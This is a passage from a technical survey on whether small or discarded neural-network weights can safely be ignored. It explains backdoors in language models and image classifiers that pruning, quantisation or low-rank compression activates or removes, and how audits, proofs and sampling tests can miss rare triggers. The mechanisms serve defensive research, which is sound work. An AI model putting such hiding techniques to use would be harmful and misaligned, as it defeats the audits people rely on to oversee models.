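The user's best guess had less effect because training the correction had raised the scores of the correcting weights. They still scored low enough for pruning to remove them, but many were probably no longer in the lowest 5%. This column is also a control, since it shows the effect of restoring the same number of low-scoring weights from a different set. As in Zhang's image classifier, a weight's low score was a poor guide to how much it contributed.

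### Pruning with safety examples

Egashira and colleagues also used dangerous requests paired with refusals as the calibration text, instead of general prose. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, the rate of harmful answers fell from 36.0% to 0.1% for Llama, from 89.3% to 1.0% for OLMo and from 86.7% to 3.7% for Qwen. The average benchmark score also fell, by 3.2 to 4.2 points.

With Wanda, the same change had little effect. The rate went from 92.3% to 93.3% for Llama, rose by 6 points for OLMo and fell by less than 3 for Qwen. The difference between Wanda and SparseGPT makes sense, because Wanda uses the calibration text only to rank weights, whereas SparseGPT's adjustments help preserve what the model does on that text, including any refusals.

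The defence also requires the user to guess what kind of behaviour an attacker might have planted. Egashira and colleagues tested it only against harmful answers, and it isn't clear that examples of refusals would help against a model that advertises a restaurant. They don't consider the defence sufficient on its own.

### Corrections that rounding removes

Quantisation can expose a planted behaviour in a similar way. Since nearby weights round to the same value, many full-precision models have the same rounded version. In the attack described in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024), the rounded weights produce harmful behaviour, and the small differences between the full-precision weights and their rounded values suppress that behaviour until the model is rounded. Rounding removes all of these differences at once.

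One attacked model with 3 billion parameters wrote secure code in 82.6% of tests at full precision, compared with 70.5% for the original. After 8-bit quantisation, its rate fell to 2.8%. In the experiments described earlier, unlearning mostly survived 8-bit quantisation. Unlearning can move a weight across a rounding boundary by chance, but this attack keeps every weight within its boundaries.

The correction here consists of small changes, which can be to large weights. Small changes can also produce the harmful behaviour itself. Garg (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, planted backdoors in networks for several applications with changes that were, on average, very small relative to the weights. Someone who read only the large weights, and rounded them to one or two digits, could miss both kinds of change.

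The quantisation attack seems easier to disrupt than the pruning attack, perhaps because it depends on each weight rounding to a planned value. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) treats the change that rounding makes to the weights as a harmful edit and corrects for it. In one test on a language model with 8-bit quantisation, this correction lowered the rate of the planted behaviour from 92.9% to 0.07%. Adding random noise to the weights lowered it to 2.73%.

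*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier attacks of this kind on image classifiers. The planted backdoors became active only when the model had been compressed and the image contained a small pattern. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time after pruning or 8-bit quantisation. Tian and colleagues recommend running security tests on the compressed model that people will use. Likewise, if people use the full model, an explanation of a reduced version has to be checked against the full one.

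### Does pruning remove ordinary backdoors?

An ordinary backdoor is already present in the full model but stays inactive until the input contains a trigger. Researchers hoped that pruning would remove such backdoors, because the parts of a network that respond only to the trigger look useless on normal data.

The first results were encouraging. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) examined backdoors in networks that recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Some neurons responded to the trigger but were almost inactive on clean inputs. The researchers removed the least active neurons from one layer until accuracy on clean data fell by about 4%. The attack's success rate dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

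These backdoors are planted versions of the units described earlier that respond only to rare patterns. An explanation that ignored every neuron inactive on clean data would have left out most of the backdoor. The harmful behaviour here was in the discarded part, whereas in Egashira and colleagues' pruning attack it was in the part that was kept.

Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs use. In the face network, pruning stopped this backdoor only after accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, pruning enough to match the earlier protection reduced accuracy on clean inputs by 55%.

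Retraining the pruned networks on clean data worked better, reducing the success rate of these pruning-aware attacks to zero for faces and speech and to 37% for traffic signs. Clean data activates the neurons that contain this kind of backdoor, so retraining changes their weights. Retraining without pruning was much less effective against the ordinary speech and traffic-sign backdoors, probably because clean data rarely activated their neurons, so their weights changed little.

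A backdoor can also end up in shared neurons when the attacker doesn't try to resist pruning. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) studied spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through timed pulses. The trigger was a change in the timing of the input, and the poisoned training examples kept their correct labels. Removing the least active neurons left the attack's success unchanged in three of six cases. The largest average drop was 28 percentage points, but it varied so much between runs that it may have been due to chance. The researchers attribute pruning's weak effect to the network learning the trigger with neurons that also process normal inputs, which left no dormant neurons to remove. They didn't test retraining after pruning.

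Results for language models are mixed. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) trained BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was an unusual sentence structure that made the model classify negative reviews as positive. They tested six ways of removing attention heads. After ordinary retraining on clean data, the model still misclassified 41.7% of negative reviews that contained the trigger. The best pruning method reduced this to 31.7%, but retraining at a higher learning rate, without pruning, reduced it to 33.4%, so removing heads may have added little.

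*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested five pruning strategies on backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In some models, the trigger switched off refusals. Removing half of the attention heads reduced this backdoor's success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the feed-forward layers reduced it to about 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score. Pruning half of the individual weights reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 2%, but the MMLU score fell to about 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The backdoor may have failed in these models because they could no longer give coherent answers.

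In other models, the trigger made answers strongly negative. Removing half of the heads or layers reduced this backdoor's success from 46% to about 26%, but the MMLU score also fell, from 58% to about 44%. At 90% sparsity, the backdoor's measured success rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU scores fell to chance. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as the backdoor persisting and sometimes growing stronger. However, the automated judge may rate text from a badly damaged model as negative even without the trigger. Comparing answers with and without the trigger at that sparsity would help distinguish these explanations.

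Attackers can also design a planted behaviour to survive pruning. *PRJack* (2024) presents a hijacking attack, which secretly trains a model to perform a second, unrelated task. The model can still perform that task after pruning, and the attack did better on pruned models than earlier hijacking attacks across several datasets and pruning methods.

A planted behaviour may also need very few weights. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made Phi-2, a 2.78-billion-parameter model, produce a chosen word in response to a trigger. The edit changed about 0.0002% of the parameters, or roughly 5,600. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited and original models had the same most likely next token at every position tested. The behaviour survived pruning, but this was a weak test because only 1% of the weights were removed. Across a wider set of models, the number of weights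 that appeared dormant, judged by magnitude, did not consistently predict whether planting a behaviour would succeed.

Pruning therefore removes some backdoors and leaves others, depending partly on whether the trigger has its own neurons or shares them with normal inputs. If a backdoor survives pruning, that is evidence that the remaining weights can produce it. A result where the backdoor disappears is harder to interpret, because pruning can break a behaviour by damaging the model in general.

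### Hidden data and hidden computation

People can also use weights to store information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to encode malicious software in a network's weights. Running the network doesn't run the software, which a separate program has to extract first. *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (2025) considers someone who is allowed to take a trained network, but not the images, out of a secure medical database. They could compress the images and hide them in the least significant bits of the network's weights.

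Weights have plenty of room for this. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier experiments on models ranging from linear regression to image networks, in which researchers could overwrite 19 to 27 of the 32 bits in each weight without degrading performance. Overwriting the last 19 bits of a weight of 0.5, for example, leaves it between 0.5 and about 0.531. Many language models store weights in 16 bits, so they have less spare room.

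These figures don't measure how much computation a network could hide. If overwriting the bits leaves performance unchanged, the bits contributed nothing that the tests detected. Overwriting them with random bits would destroy a hidden image without affecting the network's answers, but destroying a hidden computation would change the answers on at least some inputs.

In the quantisation attack, the part of each weight that rounding removes determined whether the model wrote secure code. So the finding that ordinary networks don't need their low-order bits may not hold for a network that someone has tampered with.

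Surviving pruning doesn't distinguish the two cases either. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* describes a method for hiding software that the network never uses. The method uses error-correcting codes, so the extraction program can recover the software even after pruning has damaged some of it.

### Reading only the large weights

The pruning attack implies that someone who interpreted only the high-scoring weights could seriously misdescribe the full model. For the attacked Llama model, a perfect explanation of the half of the weights that Wanda kept would predict harmful answers to 92.3% of dangerous requests, but the full model gave harmful answers to only 2.0%.

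This is an inference from the pruning results. No published study seems to have applied an interpretability method to an attacked model of this kind and checked whether the explanation included the correction. The closest is *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which examines how pruning affects known circuits, such as the one for the indirect object task. It finds that removing whole components can eliminate or reverse a circuit's contribution. The concern is that other parts of the model may compensate, so that accuracy stays high while the original mechanism is broken. But the study uses models with no planted behaviour, and it removes larger components instead of small weights.

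The inference is strongest for methods that apply a threshold to the stored weights, because the weights they keep are exactly those of a pruned model. It is weaker for methods such as Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, which combine many weights into connections between features before dropping anything. Correcting weights that all push in the same direction, like the aligned weights described earlier, could add up to one strong connection that the graph would keep, but the graph could lose a correction spread over many weak connections.

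A direct test would be to apply such a method to an attacked model on dangerous requests that the full model refuses. Researchers would already know which weights carry the correction, so they could measure how much of its effect the explanation keeps. They could then remove those weights and see whether the explanation changes along with the model's answers.

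## Proofs: when removing weights is guaranteed to change nothing

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof could rule out failures on inputs that nobody tried. Existing proofs work for single inputs or very small networks, and their guarantees weaken quickly beyond that.

### The margin bound

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that removing weights can change a network's answer to an input only if

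margin ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

Here ‖Δθ‖ is the norm of the removed weights, and L is the network's sensitivity to its weights on that input. If L is 500, a weight change of norm 0.001 moves the vector of output scores by at most 0.5. When the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, the answer can't change.

For the answer to change, a rival's score has to meet the top score. The smallest change that does this lowers the top score by half the margin and raises the rival's by the same amount, a Euclidean distance of margin/√2. The scores can move by at most L‖Δθ‖, so the answer can change only if L‖Δθ‖ is at least margin/√2.

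The earlier unit with 10,000 aligned weights of 0.001 shows why the bound is cautious. Those weights have a norm of 0.1, and the unit's sensitivity is the norm of its input, which is 100. The product is 10, which is exactly how much the sum falls if we delete them all. (The √2 isn't needed for a single output.) If the signs were random, deletion would typically change the sum by only 0.1, but the bound would still be 10. The bound depends on the removed weights only through their norm, so it must also cover the case where they all change the sum in the same direction.

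Evans and Tanner test the bound on a ResNet18 that sorts small photographs into ten classes and was trained to have a backdoor that pruning activates. For one image, the margin is 2.55 and L is about 564.

| Weights removed | Norm of removed weights | Bound | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 11% | 0.0168 (as printed) | 5.40 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
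| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

At 10% sparsity the bound is below the margin of 2.55, so the answer cannot change. At 11% the bound exceeds the margin and the guarantee ends, although the answer doesn't flip until 17%. The norm printed for 11% looks like a misprint, because it is larger than the norm for 12% and would give a bound of 13.4, not the printed 5.40. A norm of 0.0068 would fit the printed bound.

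With these figures, the removed weights can have a norm of at most 0.0032. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so if a tenth of them were removed and all were the same size, each could be at most about 0.000003. The guarantee therefore covers weights that are already almost zero. This network happened to have many of them. The norm of its removed weights grew about 46-fold between 10% and 17% sparsity, whereas it would have roughly doubled if the weights followed a bell curve. A network with fewer weights so close to zero would lose the guarantee at a lower sparsity.

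The bound is loose here because pruning isn't designed to produce a particular answer. A change chosen to flip the answer can get much closer to the limit. For changes to the last layer alone, the bound is exact, so a change that barely exceeds the limit can flip the answer if it points in the right direction. For earlier layers, Evans and Tanner derive the smallest change that produces a chosen output, provided that the later layers can be inverted near the current input. They tested the formula on a five-layer network by training one layer at a time to flip an answer with as little change as possible. For the fourth and fifth layers, the formula gives minimum norms of 0.104 and 0.105, and training found changes with norms of 0.110 and 0.112.

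### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem needs a value of L that holds over the whole region of weights between the original network and the pruned one. The value of 564 is an estimate from the slope at the trained weights, which is how fast the scores change as the weights begin to move. In an appendix, Evans and Tanner explain that this estimate is valid for changes small enough to leave the same units switched on, but they don't prove that pruning 10% of the weights is such a change.

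The bound can fail when sensitivity is estimated from small changes to the weights. In the redundant pair described earlier, two weights of 0.01 each receive an input of 100. Small changes to these weights have no effect, so the estimated sensitivity and the bound are both zero, yet removing both weights changes the output from 1 to 0. A sensitivity that held over the whole region would be about 141. The removed weights have a norm of 0.014, so the bound would then be about 2, which is large enough to cover the actual change of 1.

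So the theorem is proved, but the 10% threshold is an estimate. It is probably right for this image, since the measured margin didn't change until well past 10%. Proving a threshold would require an upper limit on the slope throughout the region, which is harder to compute and would usually give a lower safe sparsity.

The threshold also applies to only one image. If another image had the same sensitivity but a margin of 1.5, removing 10% of the weights would not be guaranteed to preserve its answer. Some inputs lie exactly on the boundary between two answers, where the margin is zero, so this bound can't cover every possible input unless we exclude those where the top two answers are nearly tied.

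The 10% figure also doesn't hold for other networks of the same design. When Evans and Tanner repeated the attack on ResNet18 with the same data, 10% pruning activated the backdoor on an average of 41% of triggered images. The standard deviation between repeats was 49 percentage points, so the backdoor must have been almost fully active in some repeats and almost absent in others.

### Small singular components

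Unlike pruning, which deletes individual weights, low-rank compression deletes whole patterns of weights. We can write any weight matrix as a sum of components, each with a strength σᵢ (its singular value), an output direction uᵢ and an input direction vᵢ. Low-rank compression keeps the k strongest components and discards the rest.

For the last layer, Evans and Tanner give the exact effect on the margin, with no need to estimate a slope. If z is the input to that layer, the margin falls by

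s = Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ σᵢ (δ · uᵢ)(vᵢ · z)

where the sum runs over the discarded components, and δ is a list with 1 for the top answer, −1 for the runner-up and 0 elsewhere. The runner-up overtakes if s is larger than the margin. A weak component can be enough. If σ is 0.05, δ · u is 1.2 and v · z is 50, the margin falls by 3.

The discarded components leave the margin unchanged in two cases:

- the input z has no part along any of the discarded input directions
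- the difference δ has no part along any of the discarded output directions

In the first case, every score stays the same. The second guarantee is weaker because it covers only the gap between the top two answers. A third answer could still score higher than both, so a full check has to repeat the calculation for every other answer.

Evans and Tanner applied the formula to a ResNet18 with a backdoor that low-rank compression activates. The margin was 19.24 on an ordinary image, and discarding the weakest of the last layer's ten components reduced it by 4.34. On an image with the trigger, the margin was 8.21, and discarding the same component reduced it by 16.74, which changed the answer. The weakest component was therefore suppressing the backdoor, much as the low-scoring weights did in the pruning attack by Egashira and colleagues.

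The experiments covered several image classifiers and the language model Phi-2, which answered questions about short passages. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that produced the attacker's answer, and the accuracy on ordinary inputs, before and after compression.

| Model | Compression | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 10 classes | Last layer, rank 10 to 8 | 10.0% → 98.4% | 93.7% → 93.3% |
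| ResNet18, 200 classes | Last layer, rank 200 to 190 | 0.7% → 99.4% | 58.3% → 57.2% |
| ResNet18, 10 classes | 20% pruned | 12.1% → 96.1% | 93.7% → 93.4% |
| MobileNetV2, 10 classes | 20% pruned | 13.3% → 15.6% | 92.6% → 92.7% |
| Phi-2 | Last layer, rank 2,560 to 1,500 | 45.5% → 86.0% | 84.0% → 77.5% |
| Phi-2 | One matrix in each of 32 layers, rank 2,560 to 2,000 | 14.0% → 99.5% | 87.5% → 55.0% |
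| Phi-2 | 20% pruned | 32.0% → over 99% | 90.0% → 64.5% |

The image attacks were hard to notice, because compression hardly affected ordinary accuracy. MobileNetV2 resisted light pruning, but at 50% sparsity its attack succeeded 95.4% of the time. The Phi-2 attacks were much less stealthy. The backdoor was already partly active before compression, and compression damaged ordinary answers far more than in a comparison model, which kept an accuracy of 88.5% after 20% pruning. (The paper also reports attacks on RoBERTa, but it prints identical figures for pruning and low-rank compression of the attacked model, so at least one set is probably a mistake.)

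Evans and Tanner also estimated how far Phi-2 could be compressed without changing its answers on a set of validation samples. The margin bound gave a rank of about 2,100. A less cautious estimate from local slopes, which they describe as a sensitivity analysis and not a formal certificate, gave about 1,900. In the attack on all 32 layers, compressing to rank 2,000 was enough to activate the backdoor. This doesn't necessarily contradict the estimate of 1,900, which comes from a theorem about changing a single layer, but treating that estimate as a safe limit for the whole model could be a serious mistake.

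### Errors that add up across layers

A proof about a whole network has to account for what later layers do to each small error. Suppose simplifying each of ten layers adds an error of 0.01, and each layer could at worst double the error it receives. The worst-case total is about 10. If the layers typically leave the size of an error unchanged and the errors point in random directions, the actual total is about 0.03. The proof has to use the worst-case total unless we can show why the errors don't line up.

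In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in some of the simplest useful transformers. They trained 151 models, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can check all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

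The researchers wanted shorter proofs based on an explanation of how the models work: the head attends mostly to the larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Where a proof doesn't calculate part of the model exactly, it assumes the most harmful values that part could take. This is a form of ablation that uses the worst possible values as the replacement, instead of zero or an average.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
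|---|---|---|
| Check every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's three routes separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group similar inputs, using the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the matrices | About 2 million | 61.0% |

The models' real accuracy is the same in every row, but the amount of harm the proof has to allow for changes. For example, setting the part of the attention score that depends on position to zero changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so that part is negligible by the usual test. A short proof can't rely on that measurement and has to bound its effect in some other way.

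The clearest failure came from the rest of the attention score, which is a product of several matrices. One direction in that product is about 620 times stronger than the next, so keeping only that direction causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the resulting proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and they suggest reasoning about typical errors instead of the worst case. That might work for ordinary networks, but it would be weaker protection against someone who had arranged the weights so that the errors add up.

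Even the successful proofs guarantee only average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs and doesn't identify which inputs those are.

Later work has widened the range of models a little. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for a ReLU feed-forward layer in a network that does clock-style addition. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to larger models is that someone must write a proof by hand for each model and task. The paper outlines how to construct a proof, in principle, from a crosscoder, a set of features learned across several layers. This proof includes an error term for features that meet at the same neuron, so the interference described earlier also weakens the guarantee.

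Accumulated errors are also a problem in practice. When researchers replace a model's activations with learned features, the features leave part of each activation unexplained. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, one group found that deleting this remainder from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

### Comparing a pruned network with its original

Another approach skips the explanation and uses software to prove that the pruned network behaves like the original. *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) used such software to simplify networks while guaranteeing that the result was equivalent to the original, exactly or within a chosen tolerance.

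The obvious method is to work out the range of possible outputs for each network and subtract, but this loses too much information. If both outputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 10, all we learn is that they differ by at most 10, even if they never differ by more than 0.01 on the same input. Differential verification tracks the difference itself. Suppose the original layer has weights W and input x, the pruned layer has weights W′ and input x′, and D = W − W′ contains the removed weights. Then

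Wx − W′x′ = W′(x − x′) + Dx

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the weights removed here. The software bounds both terms for a whole region of inputs at once. It has to loosen the bounds at any ReLU that could be either on or off within the region, so the errors still grow with depth, but more slowly.

In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues applied this method to pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN. Their tool was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. But tracking the difference didn't help to prove that two networks always choose the same answer, since even a tiny difference can change the answer when the top scores are nearly tied. They therefore proposed requiring agreement only where the original network is confident, and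 their tool proved this property in about four times as many cases as α,β-CROWN. This is a practical way to handle zero-margin inputs, where the margin bound can't guarantee agreement, but it guarantees nothing on inputs where the original network is unsure.

Teuber and colleagues also proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same answer is coNP-complete. Earlier work had proved the same for deciding whether their outputs stay within a fixed distance of each other. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Particular networks can be much easier to compare, and similar weights help, but pruning can undo some of that advantage. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes a way to reuse parts of a proof about an original network when checking its compressed version. This worked better after quantisation than after pruning, apparently because pruning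 changed the pattern of active units more.

Li, Song and Li (2026) instead relax the requirement in *SimCert*, certifying that a compressed network stays close to the original on at least a chosen share of a region of inputs. They argue that a worst-case test is too strict because it rejects a network that deviates on a single input, however rare. That is reasonable for random faults, but a network certified on 99.9% of a region could still deviate on a trigger that occupies a millionth of it.

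The networks in these comparisons are tiny compared with language models. Li and colleagues tested on classifiers for small images and on ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition adopted a new format that can express properties of several networks at once. Two of the benchmarks that require it are also based on ACAS Xu.

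The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but its benchmark tests whether one network's answer stays the same when anywhere from one to all of an image's pixels change, and doesn't compare two networks. The benchmark for vision transformers uses models with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its designers made shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Even checks on a single small network can be slow. In tests on six image classifiers trained to be robust, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each.

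Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A proof about the exact network may therefore not hold when the network runs on a computer, for inputs close to a boundary between two answers.

No one appears to have proved that a pruned language model is equivalent to its original. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether two software implementations of the same transformer language model are equivalent, but neither has any weights removed.

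Faster tools wouldn't remove every limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect. If digital signatures are secure, they can do this in any model that the inspector can only query. In certain models trained on random features, they can do it even if the inspector can read every weight.

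## Checks that would show a set of weights is negligible

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model behaves the same without some of its weights, so the evidence has to come from tests. Each test can miss some behaviours. These eight steps combine checks that researchers have mostly run separately.

Suppose a researcher downloads a language model with 8 billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The researcher wants to explain how it works while ignoring the smallest 20% of the weights in each matrix, about 1.6 billion in all. The reduced model is a copy with those weights set to zero. Without the researcher's knowledge, someone has tampered with the full model so that it gives harmful answers when a prompt contains three particular tokens in a row. This behaviour depends on some of the ignored weights, so the reduced model doesn't have it.

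In one comparison, both models score 10,000 texts of 500 tokens and write 300-token answers to 10,000 prompts. This takes about 0.8 hours on a GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations a second and generates 3,000 tokens a second. The compute estimates in the table are rough and use the same assumptions.

| Step | A bad result refutes the claim that | GPU-hours | The most a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
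| 1. State the claim | (nothing to refute yet) | 0 | The claim is testable |
| 2. Compare output distributions | The set has little effect on ordinary prompts | 0.8 | Its average effect is small, and serious differences are rare, on prompts like these |
| 3. Compare with random sets | The set does no more than its size suggests | 30 | It has about the same effect as random changes of that size |
| 4. Return the weights in groups | No part of the set has a large effect | 33 | None of the groups tried has a large effect on these prompts |
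| 5. Change the inputs | The result holds for other kinds of prompt | 8 | It holds for the kinds tried |
| 6. Search for differences | No prompt causes a serious difference | 100 | This search found no more differences than it found for a random set |
| 7. Change the rule | The result doesn't depend on the threshold | 9 | It holds for the rules tried |
| 8. Plant behaviours | The other steps would catch a hidden behaviour | 11,000 | They catch behaviours like the planted ones at a known rate |

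### Step 1: state the claim

The researcher should name the weights, the inputs and the tolerance before running any tests. In the example, the inputs are English chat requests drawn at random from a log. The tolerance allows removing the weights to change the model's top choice of next token at up to 3% of positions and to cause a serious difference on up to one request in 1,000. A difference is serious if only one of the two models, the original or the one without the weights, gives a harmful answer.

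People rarely set a numerical tolerance in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None gave a numerical tolerance in advance, and ten gave no number at all. The scoring method also needs to be chosen in advance. When Singh changed only how the software extracted answers from a model's text, the model's score on a maths test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

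The tolerance determines how large the test has to be. If d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, and m is the tolerated difference in accuracy, the number of questions needed is about

d × (2.49 / m)²

This gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the models are equally accurate. Across 1,707 comparisons of quantised models with their originals, the median d was 12%. At that median, a tolerance of 2 percentage points requires 1,855 questions, and a tolerance of 1 point requires 7,420. Harder tests don't necessarily need more questions. For a 2-point tolerance, MMLU typically needs 2,164, but GPQA, a harder science exam, needs 749 because quantisation changed fewer results on it.

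In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), models kept their original accuracy as long as the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, stayed below 0.01 nats. This result is one possible basis for choosing a tolerance. But an average can stay low despite rare failures, so the tolerance needs a separate limit on serious differences.

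### Step 2: compare whole output distributions

Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, because gains and losses cancel. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the quantised model and its original had exactly the same score, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, which had 198 questions, the quantised model missed 34 that the original got right and correctly answered 34 that the original missed.

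A more informative check is to give both models the same text and compare their probabilities at every position. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) did this for 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models. The most useful measure was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, for instance, the total variation is 0.1. The share of positions where the top token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. The 3% limit in the earlier example therefore corresponds to an average total variation of about 0.03.

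Average KL divergence is harder to interpret, because the number of changed choices grows roughly with the square root of each token's divergence. Suppose every token in one text has a divergence of 0.01, while in another text one token in 25 has a divergence of 0.25 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 in the first and 0.02 in the second, so the first would have about five times as many changed choices. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models, across different models and texts, where one clearly had more changed choices than the other. Ranking by KL divergence put the pairs in the wrong order 11% of the time, and ranking by total variation did so 1% of the time.

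Software can also produce a false zero. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested a standard function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, using 16-bit probabilities. When one 8-bit model was compared with its nearly identical original, the function understated the average divergence by 19% and gave impossible negative values on 30.2% of tokens. With a different averaging option, it returned exactly zero. Most of the error came from rounding the probabilities to 16 bits, so researchers should calculate the probabilities at higher precision.

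The researcher should report the worst-affected prompts as well as the mean effect, and should read those prompts. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites earlier findings that compressed models differ from their originals on a narrow subset of inputs, and that quantisation disproportionately affects inputs on which the original already had low confidence. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a 3-bit model differed most from its original on words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", many of which begin a new line of reasoning. Changing one of those words can redirect the rest of the answer while hardly affecting the average.

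Suppose the example passes, with an average total variation of 0.02 and no serious differences on 10,000 prompts. If serious differences occurred at rate p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The researcher can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%, as long as the prompts are a random sample of the requests the claim covers. A service that answers a million such requests a day could still have up to about 300 serious differences among them.

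This bound is almost no help with the planted trigger. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible three-token sequences, so a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of including the right one. The bound is still correct, because ordinary users almost never type the trigger, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it in every prompt.

### Step 3: compare with random sets

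A set of weights might have a small effect only because the weights are small. To check this, the researcher needs the two controls described earlier for the Junk DNA experiments. The first is to remove a random set with the same total norm, and the second is to shuffle the values of the original set and subtract them from the same number of randomly chosen weights.

With 19 random sets of each kind, the discarded set would have the largest effect of the 20 by luck only 5% of the time. Suppose the shuffled sets produce an average total variation between 0.012 and 0.014, and the discarded set produces 0.020. The discarded set is still within the tolerance, but its weights have more effect together than their size explains, so an explanation that treats them as noise would be incomplete.

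Ordinary compression looks much like noise by at least one measure. Felicio compared compression methods with random noise that changed the output distribution by the same amount. The methods moved the gap between the top two tokens by 0.915 to 1.005 times as much as the noise did. Felicio matched the size of the change in the output, not in the weights, so this comparison doesn't replace the controls above.

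*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies a similar idea to circuits. One of its tests adds random edges to a circuit, then checks whether removing one of the original edges matters more than removing an added one. Repeating such a test on many edges requires a correction for the number of tests, since 1,000 useless edges would produce about 50 false positives at the usual 5% level.

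### Step 4: return the weights in groups

A test that removes the whole set at once can miss weights whose effects cancel out. The researcher can look for these by restoring groups of discarded weights to the reduced model and checking whether any behaviour changes. In Egashira and colleagues' pruning attack, restoring the right 5% of the weights suppressed most of the harmful answers.

Suppose the example model has 32 layers. The researcher restores the discarded weights in each layer separately, then in each of ten random halves of the layers. If one layer's discarded weights add 5 to a margin and another's subtract 5, a random half has about an even chance of including only one of those two layers. The chance that all ten halves include both layers or neither is about 1 in 1,000.

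The groups of weights should follow the structure of the network. Suppose 10,000 weights scattered through the model each add 0.0005 to the margin, and another 10,000 each subtract 0.0005. A random half of the weights would contain about half of each kind, so the total would still be close to zero. Grouping by layer, matrix or sign is more likely to separate them. Adversarial ablation, which searches for the most damaging combination, is a stronger test but takes more compute.

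None of this reveals the planted trigger unless one of the prompts contains it.

### Step 5: change the inputs

A result for English chat requests might not hold for code, other languages, long documents or dangerous requests, so the researcher should repeat the comparison on each kind of input that people might use. Dangerous requests would quickly identify a model like those in the pruning attack, because the full model refuses them and the reduced model answers.

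The form of a question can affect whether a test detects damage from pruning. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used questions that a full model could answer both directly and from a list of options. After pruning, the model could often still pick the right answer from the list but no longer produce it unaided, a loss that multiple-choice tests alone would have missed.

Each new kind of input needs its own sample. If the researcher tests ten kinds with 10,000 prompts each and finds no serious differences, the rate of serious differences for each kind is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. To be 95% confident of all ten limits at once, the researcher has to raise each limit to about 0.053%.

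### Step 6: search for differences

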